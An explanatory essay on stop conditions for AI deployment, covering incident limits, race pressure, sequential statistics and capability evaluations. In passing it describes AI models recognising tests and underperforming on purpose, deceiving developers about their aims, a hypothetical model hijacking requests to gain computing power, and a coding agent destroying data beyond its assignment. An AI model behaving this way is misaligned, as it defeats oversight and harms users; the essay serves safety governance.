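# Stop conditions set in advance for AI deployment, and how race pressure erodes them

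## What a stop condition is

A stop condition is a rule, set before an AI system is deployed, that specifies what observation will halt the system, who acts on that observation, and what must be true before work resumes. Older industries have many such rules, including automatic shutdowns at nuclear plants when readings are abnormal and circuit breakers that suspend trading on stock exchanges. In AI, the practice began in late 2023, when a few companies started publishing conditions under which they would hold back a model, and it is still mostly voluntary. Competition makes stop conditions harder to follow, because a developer that halts may lose customers and time to one that continues.

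Suppose a company releases a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software by itself, to work directly on customers' systems. Customers start it 2 million times a week, and nearly every run goes well. Before the release, the company wrote down how it would respond to serious incidents, meaning runs in which the agent destroys data that the customer cannot restore within a day, exposes a password, or changes a system outside its assignment. If more than five occur in any four consecutive weeks, the head of security withdraws the agent's permission to change anything, though it may still read code and suggest edits. The company restores the permission once it knows the cause and an outside tester has tried and failed to reproduce the fault.

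That text has six parts: a measure (serious incidents), a limit (five), an observation period (four weeks), a decision-maker (the head of security), a scope (the permission to change systems) and a restart condition (a known cause and a clean outside test). The sixth incident is the trigger. If the company carries on anyway, that decision is a waiver.

### When a part is missing

If a stop condition doesn't define a serious incident, the company has to argue about every case on the day it happens. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's table, but the customer has a backup. Whoever wants to keep the product running will say the incident wasn't serious, perhaps sincerely. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Holden Karnofsky, 2024), written at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, identifies the same weakness in AI companies' early policies. Their thresholds relied on phrases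 such as "meaningfully improved assistance", which did little harm while models failed even easy tests but would leave a lot open to interpretation later.

A precise stop condition can still rely on a poor measure, such as customer complaints that lag far behind the fault. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early framework for restricting or withdrawing AI models after release, describes a hypothetical case in which a language model hijacks requests meant for other copies of itself to get more computing power, and customers start to receive irrelevant answers. When customers mark more than 3% of responses as unsatisfactory, the company's system automatically closes access for all but a few essential users. The limit works in the story, but only about a tenth of the irrelevant answers reach a person who could mark them, because the rest go straight into other software.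 If the 3% refers to all responses, roughly 30% of the traffic has to go wrong before access closes.

Without a limit, nobody knows how many incidents should worry them. Eight incidents look tolerable if last month had seven. Some developers do set limits. For example, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that xAI accepts a model for release if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal biology and chemistry test.

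The stop condition also needs a period over which incidents are counted. At 2 million runs a week, the agent passes 100 million runs in a year, and even a very safe agent will eventually have a sixth incident, so a count with no period would end up halting every successful product. A year is too long, because even with the limit scaled to match (65 incidents), thirty incidents in one fortnight would not trigger a halt.

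A stop condition needs to name who can order the stop, or crossing the threshold will lead to a meeting instead of a shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues describe a scenario in which a fault appears overnight while the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The leader of the night team shuts the model down without further authorisation because the company's written procedure allows it. Some failures happen too fast even for that. O'Brien and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software cost it $440 million in under an hour in 2012. They advise companies to consider automatic halts where the threat is well understood, and to keep a manual trigger for dangers that no threshold anticipated. They also mention Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker on the production line could pull to stop the line. By contrast, a clause in OpenAI's policy, quoted by METR, leaves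 the final decision, including the acceptance of any remaining risk, to the chief executive or a delegate.

A promise to "stop" doesn't specify which uses or which models it covers. The company might take the coding agent away from customers while its own engineers keep running it. Or it might have a plan for models still in development but none for those already in use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Meta half marks for a similar gap, since Meta had set out four steps for pausing development of a dangerous model but no process for withdrawing a released one. The reviewers thought this was probably because Meta tends to publish its models openly. A developer can do little to withdraw a model once outsiders have copies, so O'Brien and colleagues limit their framework to models that the developer serves through its own interface.

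People forget the restart condition, and without one a halt tends to end when the pressure to end it is strongest. O'Brien and colleagues want "an extremely high bar" for bringing back a model that has shown it can fail catastrophically, with extensive testing that ideally involves outsiders. They also warn that service contracts guaranteeing a minimum of running time can push a company into restoring a dangerous model, so the contracts need exceptions. They compare this with the COVID-19 vaccine trials. When a participant fell ill and the company or an independent safety board judged the event concerning, the trial paused, the board investigated and made a recommendation, and regulators could accept it or demand more information. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials. The process was cumbersome, but it prevented the company from ending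 the pause on its own.

### Gates, switches, promises and pauses

Several other arrangements resemble stop conditions. One is a release gate, a test that a system passes once, before release. Gates are useful, but they have become less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review that over 100 experts helped guide, that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. The system also changes after release as users connect it to new tools and the developer ships updates, so the system in use is soon not quite the one that was tested. Unlike a gate, a stop condition can keep operating after release.

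An off switch provides a way to stop a system but no rule for when to use it. *The Law of Stop* (2026) examined 1,213 recorded AI incidents and found that some mechanism interrupted the deployment in 241 of them, about 20%. Somebody could presumably have switched off most of these systems, but nothing interrupted the deployment in the other 80% of cases. These figures cover only recorded incidents, and in some cases there may have been nothing left to halt by the time anyone noticed.

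A company can also decide to pause a deployment after a problem appears. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta took down its language model Galactica after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues, who give these figures, suspect that companies will not keep acting this quickly. Neither model had been out long enough for other businesses to build on it, and a company may hesitate much longer when withdrawal would break its customers' products.

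The concept closest to a stop condition is the if-then commitment. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, gives the general form: if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and if necessary the developer will delay deployment or development until they are. His example is a model that can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to ensure that ordinary users can't easily get that help from it. The level of ability that triggers the commitment is a capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. An if-then commitment works as a stop condition only if a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready.

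The coding agent's rule responds to harm that has occurred, whereas an if-then commitment responds to an ability that might lead to harm. Karnofsky concedes that his framework fits badly where risk builds up over many smaller incidents, and thinks that noticing and reacting may work better there. A company that counts incidents is also noticing and reacting, but it has chosen its reaction beforehand.

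### How much to halt

A halt can be partial or complete. O'Brien and colleagues sort the options into five groups: restrictions on particular users, caps on how often anyone can use the model, removal of features, bans on certain uses, and shutdown. For the coding agent, the company might block the accounts behind a run of attacks, cap the number of runs per hour, remove the agent's permission to change files, or forbid its use in hospitals and power stations. The company can combine these measures. It can also keep a list of essential customers who retain access when everyone else loses it, though in the story of the hijacked requests those customers kept receiving stray answers until the full shutdown.

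Shutdown also comes in degrees. The company can withdraw the current model and fall back on an older one, unless the older one may have the same fault. It can cut power to the machines that run the model, destroy the model, or keep it offline until an independent reviewer approves its return.

A developer can also halt its internal use of a model or suspend training. Ending internal use matters because a developer's own staff may give an agent wider access than any customer would, and a rule that covers only sales doesn't restrict them. Suspending training goes further, and METR gives two reasons for it. A model with dangerous abilities is a danger if thieves can copy it, even before its release, and some faults, such as a model deceiving its developers about its aims, may be possible to detect and correct only during training. Of the twelve company policies that METR compared, nine contained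 conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

The range of available responses affects where a company sets its limits. Any limit can lead to a false stop, when the company halts although the true risk is tolerable, or a missed stop, when the risk is too high but the company does not halt. False stops cost money, and if they are frequent, staff learn to ignore alarms. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest a low threshold for gentle measures, such as filtering the model's output, and a high one for shutdown. A company that can halt only by withdrawing the model completely will be tempted to set its limit very high.

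### Race pressure

Race pressure is the incentive to continue that comes from believing a rival will gain if one stops. The belief creates this incentive even if the rival is months behind or about to stop as well. For a company, the rival is another developer. Customers who lose the coding agent on Monday can buy a competitor's by Friday, and some won't come back. The cautious firm loses business to a less cautious one, at least until the less cautious firm has an accident.

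Governments compete with other states, so a limit that binds only domestic companies may let foreign companies take the lead, along with any military or economic advantage it brings. This gives officials a reason not to write or enforce the limit. Karnofsky sees this as a problem with almost any way of reducing AI risk, because partial enforcement can put responsible developers at a disadvantage in a global race.

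The pressure can act before any open waiver, by biasing the judgement of whether the trigger has occurred. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that Anthropic gave this as one reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. By Anthropic's account, it had an incentive not to declare a higher threshold reached, because doing so would have brought very costly safeguards or even a pause.

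### Whether to decide in advance

The main argument for writing the rule early is that the company's managers will be under more pressure later. After the sixth incident, they have revenue to protect, customers who depend on the product, possibly lawsuits, and a public record of having called the agent safe. They may still judge well, but they were better placed to do so before the release, when setting a limit of five required no sacrifice. Early rules also allow people to agree who otherwise wouldn't. Karnofsky observes that someone who expects dangerous abilities next year and someone who thinks they will never arrive can both sign an if-then commitment, because the second person expects to pay for little more than the tests. Some safeguards also take years to build, so a developer has to know well ahead which ones it will need.

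Standards can also drift without anyone deciding to lower them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines the commitments a careful person would have written in 2020. One is to pause if AI shows what looks like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. The post argues that models have since done, or nearly done, everything on its list, and that developers should therefore pause now. This is weak evidence, because the author wrote the 2020 rules knowing what happened later. But the post does illustrate how results that were once alarming come to seem ordinary.

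The main objection is that rules written in 2020 might not have been any good. "Looks like deceptive behaviour" could mean anything from a contrived laboratory demonstration to sabotage. Karnofsky himself warned in 2024 that many of the tests and safeguards then in favour could look ill-conceived after another year or two. Bengio and colleagues call the same difficulty for governments an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

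Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, recommends writing safety rules early and expecting to replace them. He points out that nuclear regulators can quantify a limited set of ways a reactor core might be damaged, and drug regulators can run trials on defined measures of health. Nobody can yet do the equivalent for AI models that do not exist, and mature methods could take decades. AI companies release rough products and improve them rather than waiting for complete analysis, and he proposes that they treat safety rules the same way. Under this approach, critics should worry less about thin justification and more about how often a company revises its rules and whether it settles the open questions it has listed.

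Karnofsky has since become more doubtful about binding rules. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) argues that a rigid commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing if the people who wrote it foresaw the future well, but otherwise gets in the way of doing the right thing. He fears, for instance, that Anthropic's earlier policy drew effort away from more ordinary security work and towards protecting its models from theft. He wrote this as an Anthropic employee who had led the rewriting of that policy, and he is married to the company's president, so he has both inside knowledge and an obvious interest in the conclusion.

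In the replies to the post on LessWrong, one critic argued that a company that can change its promise whenever it likes has not committed itself to pausing, because the pause still depends on whether its leaders think it is a good idea. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected a new kind of framework to change drastically, and that people should judge each change on its merits. He wants it to be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, without making every change hard.

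A company could meet part of the criticism by also setting rules in advance for revising its stop condition. The maker of the coding agent might review its definition of a serious incident every quarter but commit never to loosen it during a four-week count already under way. This would prevent the crudest kind of waiver, but it would not have settled the dispute over Anthropic. Anthropic dropped its firmer promises before the thresholds that worried Karnofsky most had been reached, though its leadership thought they might be reached within two years.

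## Setting limits on failure rates and incident counts

The maker of the coding agent promised to act after more than five serious incidents in four weeks. To judge that limit, we need to know how many incidents an acceptably safe agent would have by chance in the same period. So the company first has to decide what rate of serious incidents it will tolerate. Suppose it chooses one per 10 million runs. Statistics can't supply that figure, because it is a judgement about how much harm people should bear in return for the agent's usefulness.

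Customers start the agent 2 million times a week, so at the tolerated rate the company should expect 0.8 incidents in four weeks, and six would be extremely unlikely. But an agent four times as dangerous would average 3.2 incidents and reach the six needed to halt it in only about one four-week period in ten. The company needs a longer period or a lower limit.

### From a tolerated rate to a limit

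In ten weeks the agent makes 20 million runs, and at the tolerated rate the company should expect two incidents. The actual number will vary. If incidents occur independently and at a steady rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events that have very many chances to happen. When the expected number is m, the probability of exactly k incidents is

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

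where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. With m = 2, the chance of no incidents is 13.5%. The chances of one, two, three, four and five are 27.1%, 27.1%, 18.0%, 9.0% and 3.6%. These add up to 98.3%, which leaves about 1.7% for six or more. If the company halts at the sixth incident, it therefore has a 1.7% chance of a false stop in any one ten-week period.

To find the chance of a missed stop, the company has to name a rate at which it would certainly want to halt. Take four incidents per 10 million runs, so that m = 8. The same formula gives a 19% chance of five incidents or fewer, so the rule catches the fourfold rate about 81% of the time. Moving the limit changes both kinds of error:

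| Halt at incident number | False stop at the tolerated rate | Fourfold rate caught | Fourfold rate caught if staff detect half the incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 96% | 57% |
| 5 | 5% | 90% | 37% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 81% | 21% |
| 7 | 0.5% | 69% | 11% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 55% | 5% |

If a halt costs a week's revenue and a missed stop means customers lose their databases, halting at the fourth incident may be the better choice, even with a false stop in one period out of seven. A company that mostly fears losing ground to a rival will prefer to halt at the seventh or eighth. Only more data improves both the false-stop rate and the detection rate at once. Over twenty weeks, halting at the ninth incident gives a false stop about 2% of the time and catches the fourfold rate about 98% of the time. But customers lose more data before the halt, because at the fourfold rate the ninth incident arrives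 after about eleven weeks on average, compared with about seven and a half for the sixth.

The last column of the table is the most worrying, because staff won't hear of every incident. Some customers will restore lost data themselves and never mention it, and others won't notice that the agent exposed a password. If staff hear of only half the incidents, the count at the fourfold rate averages four instead of eight, and the chance of reaching six falls from 81% to about 21%. A company that knows it misses half can lower its limit to four recorded incidents. This would give a false stop about 2% of the time, but it would catch the fourfold rate only 57% of the time, because lowering the limit doesn't recover the missing reports.

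Underreporting on this scale is realistic. The driverless-taxi company Waymo cites a US government estimate on its safety page that police never hear of 60% of crashes that damage only property and 32% of crashes that injure someone.

### What a clean record proves

A company might hope to avoid all this by proving before release that its agent meets the tolerated rate. Suppose the agent completes n runs without a serious incident. If each run has a probability p of causing one, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with the record is the one at which the company would have had only a 5% chance of being so lucky:

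(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. By this "rule of three", if there are no failures in n runs, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of an operation with no complications.

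To show that its agent causes at most one serious incident per 10 million runs, the company needs 30 million runs without one. That would take fifteen weeks of full public use, or more than eight years in a trial with 10,000 runs a day. A trial of 100,000 clean runs could not rule out a rate 300 times the tolerated one. A single incident raises the requirement to about 47 million runs, and even an agent that exactly meets the tolerated rate has only a 5% chance of completing 30 million runs without an incident.

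Driverless cars posed the same problem a decade ago. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of RAND calculated how far the cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety, using the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the standard. The number of miles they would have to drive without a death is n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R), where C is the desired confidence and R is the probability of driving one mile without a death. For 95% confidence, n is 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour about twelve and a half years.

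That easy case assumes nobody dies. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths, because (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² is about 96. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. If the cars' death rate were 20% below the human one, a test of about 5 billion miles would have only a 50% chance of showing that they are safer. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before selling the cars.

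Kalra and Paddock's calculation has held up well. According to Waymo (2026), its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026 and were adding over 4 million a week. The company still doesn't publish a separate rate for fatal crashes, because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant result. The evidence on more common harms is now strong. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 94% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Kalra and Paddock had thought a few million miles could be enough to measure rates of injuries and ordinary crashes. Waymo did the analysis itself, though it used crash reports that it must file with the federal regulator. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

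Nearly all of this evidence arrived after Waymo had opened its cars to passengers. To justify the launch, the company relied on a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. The maker of the coding agent would have to do something similar. It could also release the agent to a few customers first and add more as clean runs accumulate, so that fewer people are exposed while a high failure rate is still possible.

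### Looking more than once

The 1.7% chance of a false stop applies to one ten-week period. A year contains five such periods, so the chance of at least one false stop in a year is about 8%. A sensible rule would cover any ten consecutive weeks, including overlapping periods, and by a rough calculation this doubles the yearly chance to about one in six.

Medical statisticians met this problem when doctors began checking the results of trials still in progress. By convention, a difference between two treatments is significant if chance alone would produce one as large less than 5% of the time, but that figure assumes a single test. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated what happens when doctors test at the 5% level several times and stop at the first significant result. If the two treatments are equally good, testing five times raises the chance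 of a false finding to 14%, ten times to 19%, and a thousand times to 53%. The increase is smaller than simple addition would give because each test reuses earlier data. Companies that compare versions of a website make the same mistake. In simulations, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found false positive rates above 8% with two tests and 11% with four.

Pocock's remedy is to use a stricter significance level at every look. To keep the overall chance of a false finding at 5%, doctors who plan five looks must test at the 1.58% level each time, and with ten looks the level is about 1%. He illustrated this with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth and last analysis, the difference passed the usual 5% test but missed the 1.58% level, so he judged the result interesting but inconclusive.

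The O'Brien-Fleming boundary, which two other statisticians proposed soon afterwards, is very strict at first and relaxes as the data accumulate. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* sets out both rules. Under Pocock's rule, doctors stop when the difference, divided by its standard error, exceeds the same constant at every look. Under O'Brien-Fleming, they divide the constant by the square root of the share of the final data gathered so far, so the threshold with a quarter of the data is twice as high as at the end. In one trial on kidney treatment, *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, the protocol set the significance levels at 0.15% after 90 deaths, 1.81% after 180 and 4.37% after 270. The two extra looks raised the required number of patients only from 546 to 560.

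O'Brien-Fleming suits researchers who fear announcing a cure too soon. It suits the coding agent less well, because the company would need overwhelming evidence to halt in the first weeks, when a new agent's worst faults may well appear. Pocock's flatter boundary makes an early halt easier but a later one harder. Both methods fix the number and spacing of looks beforehand, which is awkward for a product whose use grows unpredictably. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes a more flexible version called alpha spending, in which researchers set a total chance of error and decide in advance how much of it to use as data come in. The company could do this by counting runs instead of weeks.

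In the 1940s, Abraham Wald devised the sequential probability ratio test, which allows a check after every observation. It keeps a running score that compares two candidate rates. For the coding agent, these are the tolerated rate of 0.1 incidents per million runs and a rate four times as high. An incident is four times as likely at the higher rate, so each one adds ln 4, or 1.39, to the score. Each million runs subtracts 0.3, the difference between the two rates. If the company accepts about a 2% chance of a false stop and a 20% chance of a missed one, it halts the agent when the score reaches ln(0.80 ÷ 0.02), or 3.69. Four incidents would be enough if they came within about three weeks, and six if they came within just under eight. A sudden cluster would therefore halt the agent earlier than a fixed limit of six.

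The test also has a lower boundary of ln(0.20 ÷ 0.98), or −1.59. The agent reaches it after about 5.3 million clean runs, and the test then accepts the tolerated rate. A wartime factory could then approve the goods it was inspecting, but a company whose agent stays in service has to start a new count, and each new count adds a small chance of a false stop. According to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, doctors never widely adopted Wald's test, possibly because it may not reach a decision when the true value lies between the two candidate values. An agent at twice the tolerated rate could leave the company without a decision for a long time.

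### Who reads the count

A boundary is of little use if the people who apply it want the trial to continue. Pocock surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that 33 of the teams had looked at their results while the trial was running. Of the 38 that answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. He also worried about how interim results would affect the doctors treating the patients, and recommended some secrecy.

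Large trials now often give the job to a data and safety monitoring board, an independent committee like those in the COVID-19 vaccine trials. Ciolino and colleagues write that the board's members take no part in designing or running the trial, and that only the members and one statistician see the interim results. In a Brazilian trial of a procedure for removing blood clots after a stroke, the first planned analysis came when 174 of 690 patients had completed their follow-up. The limit for that analysis was a p-value of 0.0125. The result was 0.004, and the investigators stopped enrolling patients on the advice of the board and the steering committee.

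Safety decisions are less mechanical. Ciolino and colleagues stress that a board has to weigh harm against benefit, and that the same number of heart attacks has a different meaning among heart patients than in a healthy group. A trial of the drug atabecestat in people at an early stage of Alzheimer's disease was meant to enroll 1,650 participants but ended after 557 had joined, because some showed serious rises in liver enzymes. The researchers stopped the drug at once and followed the participants for another six months. They also found that it had made thinking and memory worse. A comparison group helps, because if adverse events rise in both groups, the treatment may not be the cause. An AI company could create a comparison group by keeping some customers on the previous version of its agent.

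Ciolino and colleagues advise against treating statistical boundaries as binding, since the board may know something that the formula leaves out. That discretion is safer with a board, whose members have no product to sell, than with an AI company's managers, who could easily use it to waive the limit. A reasonable compromise would bind the managers to the limit and let an outside board grant exceptions.

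### Error budgets

Software companies already use a routine version of a stop condition. At Google, engineers set a target for how reliably a service should work, and the shortfall they allow is called its error budget. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes a game service with a target of 99.9%. If the service receives a million requests in four weeks, up to 1,000 may fail. If more fail, the team halts all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service meets its target again.

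Google keeps the service running but halts changes to it because, according to Thurgood, changes cause roughly 70% of Google's outages. For the coding agent, this would mean freezing the current version, which would help if an update caused the incidents but not if the fault was there from the start. Error budgets also draw on far more data. If a service is expected to fail 1,000 times in four weeks and the failures are independent, the count will usually be within about 60 of that number, so a 20% excess is obvious. The coding agent is expected to have only two incidents in ten weeks, which is too few to reveal a similar excess.

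Thurgood's policy contains other details that an AI developer could copy. The team must investigate any single incident that uses more than a fifth of the budget, even if the total remains within the limit. The policy also lists in advance which failures do not require a team to drop other work, such as a fault in the company-wide network. Disputes over the calculation go to the chief technology officer, who is senior but not very independent.

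The restart is less demanding than the one promised for the coding agent, because releases can resume once old failures drop out of the four-week window. Google Cloud (2018) describes an hour-long outage with no known cause, after which the engineers pause new features until the outage is more than 30 days old. The team is supposed to spend the freeze searching for the fault, but the freeze can end without the fault being found. Google Cloud still concedes that a month-long freeze after one large outage "may not be acceptable" in practice, and suggests that teams at least slow releases sharply. If Google's engineers expect pressure to soften a freeze on game updates, an AI company should expect far more pressure when a halt removes its main product.

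### What counts, and out of how many

Disputes over which incidents are serious can weaken a limit. If managers successfully argue that one in four incidents isn't serious, the average ten-week count at the fourfold rate falls from eight to six, and the chance of reaching the six-incident limit falls from 81% to 55%. A company can guard against this by counting every disputed incident until someone outside the product team rules it out.

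A definition can also be too broad. Driverless-car companies in the United States must report any contact that allegedly causes damage, and 41% of Waymo's reported collisions changed neither vehicle's speed by as much as one mile an hour. A limit on all reported crashes would therefore count many minor contacts. The federal data may also contain several reports of the same crash. The rate also depends on whether the unit is crashes or crashed cars. If two cars drive 100 miles each and collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles but one crashed car per 100 miles. Comparing a driverless fleet's rate of crashed cars with the human rate of crashes therefore makes the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is. The maker of the coding agent must likewise decide whether to count one incident or two when two agents working together destroy one database.

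Severity weights can help with trivial incidents, but they change the chance of a false stop. Suppose an exposed password counts as one point, a permanent loss of data counts as six, and the company halts at six points. If one serious incident in ten is a permanent loss, then even at the tolerated rate the chance of a false stop in ten weeks rises from 1.7% to about 19%, because a single loss is enough. The company may want that, but it should know that it has in effect set a limit of zero permanent losses. Separate limits for each level of harm are easier to understand. Each level should also include all worse harms. Waymo, for example, counts "serious injury or worse" because a count of serious injuries alone could make a technology that killed people outright look safe.

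The number of incidents also depends on how much people use the system. If customers double their use to 4 million runs a week, an agent failing at the tolerated rate will average four incidents in ten weeks, and the chance of a false stop will rise from 1.7% to 21%. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that reported incidents with self-driving cars fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, while the miles driven rose by a factor of about 3.3. The total number of incidents therefore almost doubled, so a limit on the total could have halted the technology even though it was getting safer.

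So the company should count incidents per run, provided it knows the number of runs. Outsiders often can't calculate a crash rate for driverless cars, because many companies don't publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports crashes in the United States, but for this reason it can compare only the kinds of crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 Waymo crashes in four cities over less than a year, but estimates the distance at 100 to 130 million miles, so the rate could be about 5 per million miles or more than 6. A developer knows its own usage, but it can inflate the number of runs. If it splits every task into ten runs, the agent may cause ten times as many incidents per task and still meet the limit, so the rule has to define a run as carefully as an incident.

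Updates raise another difficulty. The rule of three requires independent events and a constant probability, as *O'Reilly's Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, notes, and an update may change the probability. If the company replaces the agent every four weeks, each version completes only 8 million runs, and even a record with no incidents would be consistent with a rate almost four times the tolerated one. Waymo combines the mileage of all its software versions, arguing that splitting it would make the statistics too weak. That is a fair way to judge the company's record to date, but it can't show whether the newest version is safe. The maker of the coding agent could carry over old incidents, but not clean runs, to each new version. This would be unfair to a version that had fixed the fault, but it would stop the company from clearing its record with a minor update.

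### Failures that come together, and failures too rare to count

Copies of one model share its faults. If a common software library changes its format, agents at fifty companies may delete the wrong files on the same afternoon. The Poisson calculation is badly wrong here because it assumes that incidents are independent. If incidents arrive in groups of three but their average number stays the same, a rule that halts at the sixth incident will halt at the second group. The chance of a false stop then rises from 1.7% to about 14%, while the chance of catching the fourfold rate falls from 81% to about 75%.

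Counting each group as a single fault would restore the independence, but it would badly understate the harm, because customers at all fifty companies have lost their files. It makes more sense to keep two limits, one on the number of separate faults and another on the number of customers that any single fault may affect before the agent halts. Shared faults also make a clean record less informative, because thirty million runs may mostly repeat a few common tasks and so provide little evidence about the unusual task that would make every copy fail.

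Some failures are too rare to manage by counting incidents. Suppose the company will accept an agent that disables a hospital network once in 10 billion runs. At 2 million runs a week, that is about once a century, and the company would need almost three centuries of use without a failure to show that the agent meets that limit. The company probably should set the limit at zero and halt after the first case, but the halt would come only after the damage to the hospital.

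*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three because its pessimistic estimates compound when people combine risks. If the company has seen none of five kinds of catastrophe in n runs, adding the separate bounds gives 15/n, whereas treating the five as one category gives 3/n from the same record.

Near misses provide more events to count. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) responded to the RAND calculation by proposing to count crashes instead of deaths. He argued that seat belts and air bags would still keep most crashes from becoming fatal, and that about a million miles would be enough to show that a driverless car crashes no more often than a human driver. Martyn Thomas (2016) replied that this held only if the car drove "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as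 the human drivers.

For the coding agent, a near miss might be a run in which it tries to delete live data and a permission check blocks the command. If near misses happen a hundred times as often as serious incidents, the company should expect about 20 a week at the tolerated rate and 80 at the fourfold rate, so it could tell the two rates apart within days.

The method depends on a stable ratio between near misses and real harm, and Waymo's record is a reason for caution. Its cars have about 18% as many injury crashes as human drivers but only about 6% as many serious ones. Predicting the serious crashes from the injury crashes at the human ratio would therefore have given a number about three times too high. That error was on the safe side, but with the coding agent it could go the other way, for instance if the permission check stopped working. Commands that used to end as near misses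 would then destroy data, so the near-miss count would fall as the agent became more dangerous.

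## Using evaluation results as a limit

A developer that fears its model could help someone start an epidemic has to halt based on evidence of what the model can do, not on a count of incidents. Most of that evidence comes from evaluations, which are tests of a model's abilities. To set a limit, the developer describes the ability a model would need to contribute to the harm (the capability threshold), chooses a test to measure that ability, and picks the score that will trigger the halt. Each choice is a judgement, and a mistake in any of them makes that score misleading.

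### From a feared harm to a score

One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for its Claude models, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is an AI system that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Somebody still has to decide how much help is significant, and compared with what. Painter, who directs policy at METR and helps companies write these thresholds, says in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (2025) that companies often ask whether a test measures added danger or only shows that a model can do what people could already do with a search engine.

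The wording can also change quickly. The separate threshold for new kinds of weapon in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) covered weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. By the end of May, damage comparable to COVID-19 was enough, but the model also had to be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model could therefore cross one version and not the other.

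Testers can't ask a novice to make a real weapon, so they use substitutes, such as written questions about laboratory problems. A model might answer all of these and still be little use to a novice whose cultures keep dying, or fail many of them and still supply the one piece of advice the novice lacked. It is also hard to choose which score should be the limit. If specialists average 60% on the written test, setting the limit at 60% means assuming that a model becomes dangerous when it matches a specialist on paper, but a novice may need much less knowledge than a specialist has, or may mainly need practical skill.

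A low score doesn't necessarily show the limit of what a model can do. Painter distinguishes between exploring a model's abilities and finding an upper bound on them, which requires testers to set increasingly hard tasks until the model fails. In 2025, AI companies mostly argued that their models were safe because they weren't yet capable of the feared harm, and only an upper bound supports that argument. But testers are running out of tasks that models fail. According to Painter, METR devised AI research tasks that would occupy an expert for eight hours, then found that models already did about as well as the experts had in their first two hours. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's reading of a long Anthropic document, reports that by that month the company's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, meaning that models scored so near the top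 that the tests could no longer measure how capable they were.

### Effort, margins and doubt

A model can also score badly because of poor elicitation, the effort to draw out its full ability by, for instance, giving it tools, letting it reason step by step, or taking the best of many attempts. Anthropic (2026) admitted, when reviewing the first year of its policy in 2024, that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques of this kind. Better elicitation can raise scores substantially. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with neutral supporting software and 99.9% with a specialised version. If the limit were 80%, the developer could decide whether the model exceeded it by choosing which software to use.

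For a safety limit, the higher score is usually the more relevant one, because users and anyone who steals the model will look for whatever set-up works best. They also have more time than the testers. METR (2026) had ten business days of access for its capability tests of Claude Opus 5.5. Ordinary elicitation also cannot reliably correct for a model that recognises a test or underperforms on purpose.

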